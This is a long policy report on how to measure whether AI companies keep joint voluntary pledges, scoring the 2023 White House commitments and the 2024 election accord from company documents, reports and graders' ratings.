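# Measuring whether AI companies keep their joint pledges

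## Joint AI pledges and the ways to check them

A joint pledge is a public, voluntary promise that several companies make in a shared text. Since 2023, groups of AI companies have made such pledges about safety testing, deceptive election content, labels on AI-made pictures and outside audits. A signer's follow-through is what the company does after signing, measured against the text it signed. A signer that breaks a pledge usually faces no penalty.

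Governments convene many of these pledges, partly because they are quick. After seven companies made commitments at the White House in July 2023, the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023) pointed out that officials can create and refine such measures much faster than laws. A pledge can also cross borders more easily than a national law, as the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* notes. Pledges can serve as trial runs for laws, too. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* argues that a practice that works voluntarily gives lawmakers evidence that a rule requiring it would also work. Finally, a pledge avoids the court challenges that companies might bring against a law forcing them to hand data to outsiders,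 a risk that Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* illustrates with a legal dispute over a Maryland disclosure law for online platforms.

Companies that sign a joint pledge can choose how to meet it, and they gain goodwill on the day they sign. They may also get lighter regulation. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that the president called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures. The vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

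When a pledge carries no penalty for non-compliance, a company can sign it and change nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that signing can itself create an illusion of serious action. Someone therefore has to check what companies do after signing, but this often doesn't happen.

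### Why checking lapses

Press coverage of a joint pledge peaks when companies sign it. The deadlines come months later, and evidence of what the companies did comes later still. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave signers from May 2024 until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their safety policies. Wang and colleagues published their scoring of the July 2023 White House commitments in August 2025, two years after the first companies signed.

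Once the signing ceremony is over, there may be no one responsible for checking whether companies keep a pledge. Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor what companies did. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found the same gap in the 2024 election accord, which lacked compulsory reporting, agreed metrics and any provision for an outside audit (*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025).

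Researchers have measured this loss of attention for corporate climate targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 firms whose greenhouse gas reduction targets expired in 2020. Of these, 633 met the target, 88 missed it and 320 disclosed no outcome. The media covered three of the 88 missed targets and none of the 320 undisclosed outcomes. All three firms had already admitted the failure in their sustainability reports, so reporters seem to have relied on what firms chose to disclose.

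Announcing a target improved a firm's media coverage and its scores from environmental rating agencies, but missing one had no statistically significant effect on either. Each firm set its own target, so these results are only a loose guide to joint pledges. But the targets should have been easier to check than most AI pledges, since each had a number, an end date and a common disclosure system. Even so, the outcomes of almost a third went unreported.

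### Five questions

Asking whether a company "kept its pledge" can mean any of five things. Suppose a company promises that its image generator will mark every picture with provenance data, a watermark or attached record showing that AI made or altered the file.

- Did the signer report anything? The company publishes an account of its work on marking pictures.
- Did it adopt a policy? Its managers issue a rule that every picture must carry the mark.
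- Did it act on the policy? The pictures that people download do carry the mark.
- Did it act because of the pledge? Without the pledge, it would have left them unmarked.
- Did the action reduce harm? Fewer people mistake a fake for a photograph.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The company could mark every picture and never mention it, or publish an excellent policy that its engineers ignore. It could also do everything it promised to no effect if social networks strip the mark from each picture users upload.

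Whether a pledge caused a company's behavior depends on the counterfactual, which is what the company would have done had it never signed. The baseline, which is what it was already doing before it signed, does not settle this alone. If the invented company had been marking its pictures for a year before it signed, it has kept its promise, but the pledge did not start the practice. The pledge might still have stopped the company from dropping the practice later. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers publish a progress report, for instance after six months, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the commitments changed anything.

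Work on safety frameworks makes similar distinctions. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and what it does when a model reaches set thresholds. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has separate criteria for effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risk down if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can tell). A single overall grade would hide cases where a company adheres to a weak framework.

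### Four kinds of evidence

A self-report is a signer's own account of what it has done, accepted without outside checking. For example, Anthropic's web page *Voluntary Commitments*, last updated in July 2026, describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" the pledges it has joined. Such a page shows that the signer reported. Its account of the signer's policies and actions may be accurate, but readers cannot tell from the page alone. Collecting many self-reports in one place does not solve this problem. The Brennan Center graded signers' claims under the election accord for substance and breadth, but said it had not verified them.

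Document scoring means rating a company against a fixed list of criteria, using only what the company has published. The scorer first breaks each broad promise into indicators, which are narrow yes-or-no questions. For example, one White House commitment covers research on the risks AI poses to society. Wang and colleagues turned it into four indicators, one of which is whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company scored 1 on each indicator if its public documents gave enough evidence and 0 otherwise. This has an advantage over self-reports because every company faces the same questions, including awkward ones it would have left out.

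Document scoring works best on policies, because the published document is the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A high score shows that a company has made detailed promises, but documents written by the company are weak evidence of whether its staff carry them out.

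In a product test, the tester uses a company's product as a member of the public would and checks whether it behaves as promised. For the invented image company, the tester would generate pictures and check each one for the mark. The tester does not need the company's permission or have to rely on its honesty, and can test a signer that has never reported anything. But a test covers only one version of a product on the days of the test, and it cannot check promises about internal conduct, such as guarding a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained system) against theft.

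Only a third-party audit can check those. In such an audit, an outside body with access to internal records or systems examines the company and reports a judgement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes one method. The reviewer lists the commitments in a company's framework and the concrete outcome each one requires. For example, the "safety case", the company's argument that a model is safe enough, must stay accurate after release. The reviewer then breaks each outcome into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify risk, and checks them one at a time. In one mock control from the paper, the reviewer marks yes or no for whether the company has designated two team members as safety-case monitors.

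Audits of this kind are rare in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as including access to non-public information, and observes that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. A developer that opens its records can still heavily influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

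| | Reported? | Adopted a policy? | Acted on it? | Because of the pledge? | Reduced harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Yes | Signer's word only | Signer's word only | No | No |
| Document scoring | Yes | Yes, if the policy is public | Only as far as documents show | No | No |
| Product test | No | No | Yes, for visible features | Not alone | Not alone |
| Third-party audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, including internal conduct | Not alone | Not alone |

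The last two columns are nearly empty because all four methods cover signers, mostly after they have signed. Researchers also need a baseline and a comparison, usually with similar companies that did not sign, to learn whether a pledge had any effect. Finding out whether harm fell requires measuring it.

### The problem of silence

Suppose ten companies sign a pledge. A year later, a researcher finds that four can show they complied, one has clearly breached the text, and five have said nothing. The share of signers that complied could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what the five silent companies did.

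The evidence is consistent with the share of companies that kept the pledge being anywhere from 40% (four out of ten), if all five silent companies broke it, to 90% (nine out of ten), if all five kept it.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general form of this reasoning, which economists call partial identification. The true rate is a weighted average of the rate among companies that reported and the rate among those that did not. Half of the ten signers reported, and 80% of that half complied. Write q for the unknown rate among the silent half:

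true rate = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × q) = 0.4 + 0.5q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the true rate can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The width of this range, 50 percentage points, equals the share of companies that stayed silent. With a thousand signers and half of them silent, the range would still be 50 points wide. It narrows only when somebody finds out what the silent companies did or makes an assumption about them.

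Headline figures usually rely on such an assumption, which often goes unstated. Counting silence as failure sets q at zero. Leaving the silent companies out of the calculation sets q at 80%, because it assumes they behaved like the companies that reported. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. The climate targets show how much the choice of assumption changes a real result.

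| Treatment of silent firms | Ten invented signers | 1,041 climate targets |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 = 40% | 633 of 1,041 = 61% |
| Drop from the sum | 4 of 5 = 80% | 633 of 721 = 88% |
| Count as successes | 9 of 10 = 90% | 953 of 1,041 = 92% |

In the climate case, many of the silent firms still disclosed their emissions. Jiang and colleagues used those figures to work out the missing results for silent firms with absolute targets (a cut in total emissions, as opposed to emissions per unit of output), and found that 63.2% would have missed their targets. Leaving out the silent firms would therefore make the overall success rate look too high. But more than a third of these firms would have met their targets, so counting them all as failures would be wrong too. If the same proportion held for all 320 silent firms, which is a guess, the overall success rate would be about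 72%.

Silence probably hides failure more often than success. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx, two of the firms whose missed targets made the news, underperformed by about 5.8% and 4.2% respectively in the days around the coverage. Two cases prove little, but Jiang and colleagues infer that firms that admit a failure may suffer more than firms that hide it.

AI companies can also have good reasons not to disclose what they do. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. A pledge also may not require disclosure. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Their method nonetheless gives 0 both to a company whose documents fall short and to one with no relevant documents. The Brennan Center likewise used a single rating for "failure to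 report/no progress". Such scores are best read as minimum estimates of compliance, and even then only if the published claims are true. Where a pledge includes a promise of openness, as the election accord did, a company that publishes nothing breaks that promise, but its silence doesn't show whether it kept the others.

### The main pledges by date

- Late 1980s: Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety pledge, an older comparison from outside AI.
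- July 2023: the White House voluntary commitments, eight promises on safety, security and trust, with seven signers at first and 16 by July 2024.
- October 2023: the G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, to which a reporting questionnaire was a later addition.
- February 2024: the AI Elections Accord, eight promises on deceptive AI content in elections, with 27 signers.
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit by 16 companies.
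- July 2025: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, one of several European codes that companies can sign.
- September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text on controls and auditing, with six signers.

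## The 2023 White House commitments, scored from company documents

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. "red-team" their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses, with staff and outside experts, on risks that include weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias;
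2. share information about risks with other companies and governments, and join a forum that develops safety standards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from outside attackers and from their own staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws, either through new bounties, contests or prizes or by adding AI systems to an existing "bug bounty" (a scheme that pays people for finding flaws);
5. help people recognise AI-made sound and pictures, using provenance data and detection tools;
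6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety test results;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support public education about AI.

Some commitments are concrete enough to score as kept or not, such as the third, which includes limiting access to model weights to people whose job requires it. The seventh is harder to score because companies "commit generally" to things like protecting children, which could mean almost anything. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

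Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, 2023). Apple followed on 26 July 2024 (White House, 2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told Tech Brew (2024) that Apple's signature was "a natural outgrowth" of the AI products it had launched that June.

The White House changed the scope of the pledge between the first two rounds. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July text covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* calls this focus on frontier models notable. Read literally, these commitments did not cover a company's next model if it was good but not the best in the world. The White House's *Voluntary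 AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) instead covers models more powerful than the signer's own current best. It also recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI.

Promises that don't concern particular models, such as the one on trust and safety teams, apply under either version. The companies intended all eight commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

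### From wording to scores

Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text. They scored all 16 signers on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis. They considered this fair because each company controls its own score through what it chooses to publish.

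The researchers began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, blog posts and product policies. They then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the linked pages themselves. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team discussed and resolved disagreements. For indicators about a particular model, they chose one flagship per company, such as o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Phi-4 for Microsoft.

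Scoring the seventh commitment took a lot of interpretation. Besides protecting children, its indicators cover empowering the trust and safety team (the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content), advancing AI safety research and advancing privacy. The text does not explain "empowering", so the researchers required a company's documents to name such a team and indicate that it has adequate resources or authority.

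Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's safety team can block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but scored 0 because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team.

The other tests were easier. Ten companies earned the privacy point for working to reduce privacy risks from a model's responses or from stored user data. Eleven earned the point for protecting children, several of them through a partnership with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse. The signers also earned 12 points for safety research, which brought their total on this commitment to 35 of a possible 64 points, or 55%.

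That percentage depends heavily on the threshold the researchers set for each point. A company with a powerful safety team under another name could get 0, while Salesforce earned a point for belonging to an anti-abuse task force. The source for that membership dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed the pledge, so a point doesn't show that the pledge changed anything.

### Who scored well, and on what

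OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with four points (13.3%), though it had only five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15 months. The mean score was 53.3%.

The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association focused on the safety of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, because Forum membership alone earned a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, the averages would be about 73% and 42%, so most of the gap would remain.

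Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, while those that signed in September scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better, since two extra months seem too short to explain the gap.

The table adds up the points in the study's grid of 480 scores.

| Commitment | Indicators | Points awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
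| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Provenance | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |

The 92% for provenance is misleading because eight of the 16 companies, including Anthropic, IBM and Nvidia, had no flagship model that made pictures or sound, and the researchers automatically gave them full marks. The eight that did make such models earned 27 of 32 points, or 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Six of the eight companies with such models sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a shared standard for provenance data. Apple was the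 only one of the eight to score 0. It had said it intended to label AI-made images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

Automatic points raise the overall scores too. They account for 36 of the 256 points awarded in the grid: 32 for those eight companies, one for Amazon (whose flagship had no audio) and three for Palantir on weight security. If questions that don't apply to a company are dropped instead, the signers earn 49.5% of the available points. The Forum members' score hardly changes, at about 74%, but the other ten companies' score falls from 40.7% to about 34%. Companies with few relevant products therefore look better in the published ranking than their documents justify.

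The results on public reporting deserve more weight than the others because companies had promised to publish this information. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps sell them, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only five published evaluations of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and only five published results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described their adversarial testing methods but left out the results, although the commitment includes publishing "the results of adversarial testing".

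Whether those omissions break the pledge depends partly on which models it covers. Wang and colleagues scored flagship models largely because the September text refers to each company's most advanced model. But Amazon, Google and Meta had signed the July text, which covered only models more powerful than any on the market. A company could argue that its flagship fell outside that definition, but under that reading it had promised very little.

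### How reliable are the scores?

The two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 pairs (75.6%), which the paper calls "substantial agreement". But two people scoring at random will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Suppose each scorer awarded a point about 53% of the time, the rate in the final results. By chance, both would then award a point in 28% of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both would withhold it in 22% (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree about half the time:

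kappa = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The exact figure depends on how often each scorer gave a point, but modest differences in those rates barely change it. On the widely used scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61, so "moderate" is the better word here.

The 117 disagreements average about seven per company, so small differences in the ranking, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, mean little. Forum members scored an average of ten points higher than the other companies, which is too large a gap to attribute to scoring noise. The final scores are probably more consistent than the kappa of 0.51 indicates, because the researchers refined their criteria as disagreements arose and then discussed each disputed score. Having a new pair of scorers apply the finished criteria would be a better test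 of consistency.

The paper also gives two conflicting averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three weight-security points by default in the appendix because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. The signers have 11 of 48 points (22.9%) with those three included and 8 of 48 (17%) without them. The body reports 22.9% but also states that 11 companies scored 0 and that none received full marks, which is true only if Palantir gets 0. The 17% figure is better because it counts only points that companies earned with evidence.

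Palantir also accounts for most of a mismatch in the company scores. The printed scores of the eight September signers average 42.9%, not the stated 44.6%, a difference of four scoring points in total. Three are default points left out of Palantir's score in the text. The fourth is a point for sharing information with other companies, which Scale AI has in the grid but not in the appendix. Adobe's 36.7% is correct, since it earned 11 of 30 points in the appendix, although raising it to 50% would also close the gap exactly.

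The overall mean also varies between versions of the paper. Wang and colleagues give 54% in the abstract of their paper for AIES, an AI ethics conference, and 52% in the abstract for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The mean calculated from the grid is 53.3%. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to quote the scores to a decimal place as if they were measurements.

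The rubric sometimes requires more than the companies promised. The fourth commitment lets a signer set up a new bounty *or* add AI to an existing one. The study scores these as separate indicators, so Google, which expanded its existing programme to cover generative AI, gets only half marks. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies (50%) met this commitment, compared with the reported average of 34%.

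The scoring standard also varies between companies. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce reported two external exercises of its own and IBM had hired an outside firm, yet both scored 0 because their documents gave too little detail. The commitment calls for a detailed testing regime covering all major releases within scope, and taking part in one event seems weak evidence of that.

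### Objections to scoring from documents

Wang and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the pledge was public and high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. This is their reply to the complaint that the companies never promised to publish most of this information.

The researchers concede slightly too much by treating the sixth commitment as the only one that required disclosure. In the first commitment, signers also agree to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their transparency reports. If the model was in scope, a company that publishes nothing about its red-teaming has broken part of its promise. The objection holds for the remaining commitments.

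Security is the hardest commitment to score from company documents, since companies have good reason to keep their defences secret. But the researchers point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI described a system that controls which staff can reach its model weights. Other companies could presumably publish similar information with little risk.

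This is a good argument for more disclosure, but the 17% still doesn't measure security. Cohere, for example, stated that only employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure, which may well hold its model weights. It scored 0 because the statement did not mention weights specifically.

The scoring could also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited helpful steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them, so that they could apply one consistent minimum standard, but they question whether commitments this vague are meaningful at all. Their rule is defensible because weighing a company's good conduct against its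 bad would have required far more judgement than a yes-or-no score allows. But under this rule, "protects children" in the results means only that a company took some helpful steps.

The researchers rejected some of the companies' own claims to have met a commitment. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers required sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

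Even so, a document that passes this kind of scrutiny can describe practices the company doesn't follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives an example from outside this group of signers. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's properties and tests), even though it had committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results.

### The first-anniversary reviews

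Journalists checked the commitments before any researchers scored them. In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done about each promise, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting.

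Merve Hickok, a lecturer quoted by the University of Michigan School of Information in connection with the article, saw "some good practices" in how companies handled their own products. But she thought they were nowhere near where they needed to be on governance and protecting rights.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published on the same anniversary, relied more on outside critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, said most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. For instance, the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the pledge names. Meta replied that it tested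 for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. The later scoring supports his criticism, as both companies got 0 for covering the full list of risks.

The two accounts of OpenAI's bug bounty contradict each other. Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2024 that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues awarded OpenAI both bounty points, stating that it had expanded the programme to include model issues. Their source is an OpenAI page from 2023, so a change made after Stein-Perlman spoke can't explain the difference. If he was right, OpenAI should lose both points under the study's criteria and drop to 76.7%, level with Google and behind Anthropic.

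The journalists could also use evidence that the researchers had excluded. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". The 2025 study gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming based on documents that mainly concerned a different model, o1. Both accounts could be accurate, but the pledge covers all major releases within scope, and a company chooses which ones to document well.

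Miller (2024) reports in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that companies said they were working to fulfil the commitments, while former employees and board members took their warnings to lawmakers.

Since then, nobody appears to have rescored the 16 companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 2025 study. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* assesses the design of AI companies' voluntary commitments, including the White House ones, and rates it "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two, but it does not score the companies' conduct. The most detailed public record of whether companies kept the White House commitments therefore stops at the end of 2024 and covers models that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since replaced.

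## The 2024 election accord and what its signers reported

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, a group of technology companies announced a joint pledge on AI fakes in elections. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year, and apparent fakes had already turned up in two campaigns. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) described audio that imitated President Biden and discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's January primary. Before Slovakia's election the previous September, a recording seemed to show a leading candidate claiming to rig the vote.

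Executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok announced the accord, and twelve other companies also signed it, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Seven more joined later. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists all 27 signers, which include social networks, AI developers, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, the code-hosting site GitHub, security firms such as McAfee, and the chip designer Arm.

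X was a surprise signer. KSL's *Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery* noted that Elon Musk had sharply cut the company's content-moderation teams after buying it. On the day of the signing, X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, promised to combat AI threats while "maximizing transparency".

### What the signers promised

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover written text, such as a chatbot's answer that gives the wrong polling date, or models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

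The companies committed "through 2024" to:

1. develop and implement technology against such fakes, including provenance data;
2. assess their models to understand the risk of deceptive election content;
3. seek to detect such content on their platforms;
4. seek to address what they detect "appropriately";
5. share best practices with each other, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals;
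6. be open with the public about how they deal with such content;
7. keep engaging with civil society groups, academics and other experts;
8. support efforts to make the public more aware of the problem.

Some of these commitments include specific actions, while others only suggest them. In the first, companies promise to develop technology "by supporting" new tools, continuing to invest in provenance and working toward machine-readable marks on realistic AI-made content. The fifth has the same structure ("by sharing best practices"). The word "by" makes the listed actions part of the promise. The third commitment only suggests detection tools and reporting channels, introducing them with "this might include", and the sixth and eighth introduce their suggestions with "for instance".

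Even the binding parts are loosely worded. A company can spend a year working toward attaching marks, "as appropriate", without attaching any. The second commitment is the firmest of the eight because it offers no choice of actions, so the only question is whether a company assessed its models for this risk.

A signer could also meet much of the accord by carrying on as before. WYSU's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) observed that the text largely described work already under way, and two of the commitments use the word "continuing". In later progress reports, Adobe cited an authenticity group it had co-founded in 2019, and Arm cited a cybersecurity accord from 2018. Both are relevant to the promises, but they predate the accord, so they are part of the baseline against which progress is measured.

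### Three occasions to report

The accord set no schedule for reporting. What the public knows about follow-through comes from three occasions, two of which outsiders created.

The first attempt to find out what the signers had done came from Mark Warner, who then chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee. In May 2024 he told reporters it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop. On 14 May he sent the signers letters asking what they had done, including one to Google's chief executive (Warner, 2024). He published the replies on 7 August. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) lists 20 companies that answered and four that did not: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota.

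Warner found that many companies had clear policies against misuse and had tested their models before release. But he saw a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in the enforcement of those policies, and he was "deeply concerned" that the companies had no robust, standardised way to share information about fakes. The second criticism concerns the accord's fifth commitment. Some of his other complaints went beyond the accord, because he had also asked about misuse outside elections, such as financial fraud against older people.

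Signers reported a second time on the accord's own website. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* collects companies' statements on what they had done between February and September 2024, so it stops before the US election in November. Companies chose their own format, and Google covered the first four commitments together. Anthropic described testing its models for misuse before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico and elsewhere, and it had published its method. LG AI Research described ChatEXAONE, an assistant for LG Group employees that cites its sources, although the accord excludes models meant mainly for business use.

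The third occasion came after the US vote. On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center began asking all 27 signers for updates, and twelve responded. It also asked companies that had signed the White House commitments about those, and some replies dealt with little else. Ellen Schrantz's reply for Amazon (2025) covered security, red-teaming and watermarks but did not mention elections. Inflection went through the eight White House commitments one by one and did not mention elections either.

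Other replies contained figures that look like results. OpenAI estimated that in the month before the US election ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the main candidates and President Biden. TikTok said that, of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies in the third quarter of 2024, it found over 97% before anyone reported them.

Neither figure shows how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI did not estimate how many such requests got through. TikTok's percentage covers only videos the company removed, so fakes that nobody caught don't lower it. The policies behind those removals also cover much more than AI fakes.

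### How the Brennan Center graded the reports

In February 2025 the Brennan Center graded every signer on every commitment, separately for each occasion. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) sets out the rules:

- "Met" required ample claims of specific actions that covered the breadth of the commitment, which usually meant most of the accord's own examples.
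- "Partial" was for claims that were too vague or too narrow.
- "Not met" covered both a missing report and a report that left the commitment out.
- "Not applicable" was for companies whose products made a commitment irrelevant, or who told the Brennan Center so. Arm, for example, did not need a content policy.

The graders applied more scrutiny to commitments that the accord worded as binding than to those it worded as suggestions. They took the companies' claims as true. The final results use each company's best grade on each commitment across the three occasions.

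The Brennan Center found that 85% of companies gave Warner some information. This matches 22 of 26 signers, counting the 20 that wrote to him plus GitHub and LinkedIn, which Microsoft's letter covered. The 26 exclude Zefr, an advertising-technology company that signed the accord but that Warner's office had not contacted.

The Brennan Center also said that fewer than half of the companies used each of the other two opportunities to report. This is correct for its own request, which 12 of the 27 signers (44%) answered. But its rating sheet (Brennan Center, 2025) shows website updates from 14 of the 27 (52%). That share falls below half only if GitHub and LinkedIn are counted as part of their owner, Microsoft, though both signed separately.

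Companies that reported covered an average of 66.4% of the commitments, and 75% in their replies to Warner. The table adds up the best grades in the rating sheet.

| Commitment | Met | Partial | Not met | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2. Assessing models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 3. Detection | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Addressing fakes | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5. Sharing across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
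| 6. Openness with the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7. Engaging with experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 8. Public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 75 | 59 | 62 | 20 |

Signers met 38% of the commitments that applied to them, partly met 30% and failed to meet or report on 32%. Google and OpenAI were rated "met" on all eight commitments, while NetApp and Zefr were rated "not met" on all eight because neither reported anything.

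Openness with the public has the smallest share of full marks (6 of 23), followed by assessing models (6 of 21). The low score for assessing models is striking because that promise left the least room for interpretation. Microsoft reported on all three occasions and did well on most commitments, but it never mentioned assessing its existing models for this risk. It may not have assessed them, or it may have done so without reporting it.

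According to the Brennan Center, missing reports account for 65.5% of its "not met" grades (220 of 336). That percentage combines the grades from all three occasions, so a company counts again each time it missed one. It doesn't show that most of the failures in the final results come from companies that never reported. Meta answered Warner and posted an update on the website, but its missing December report added eight "not met" grades to the total.

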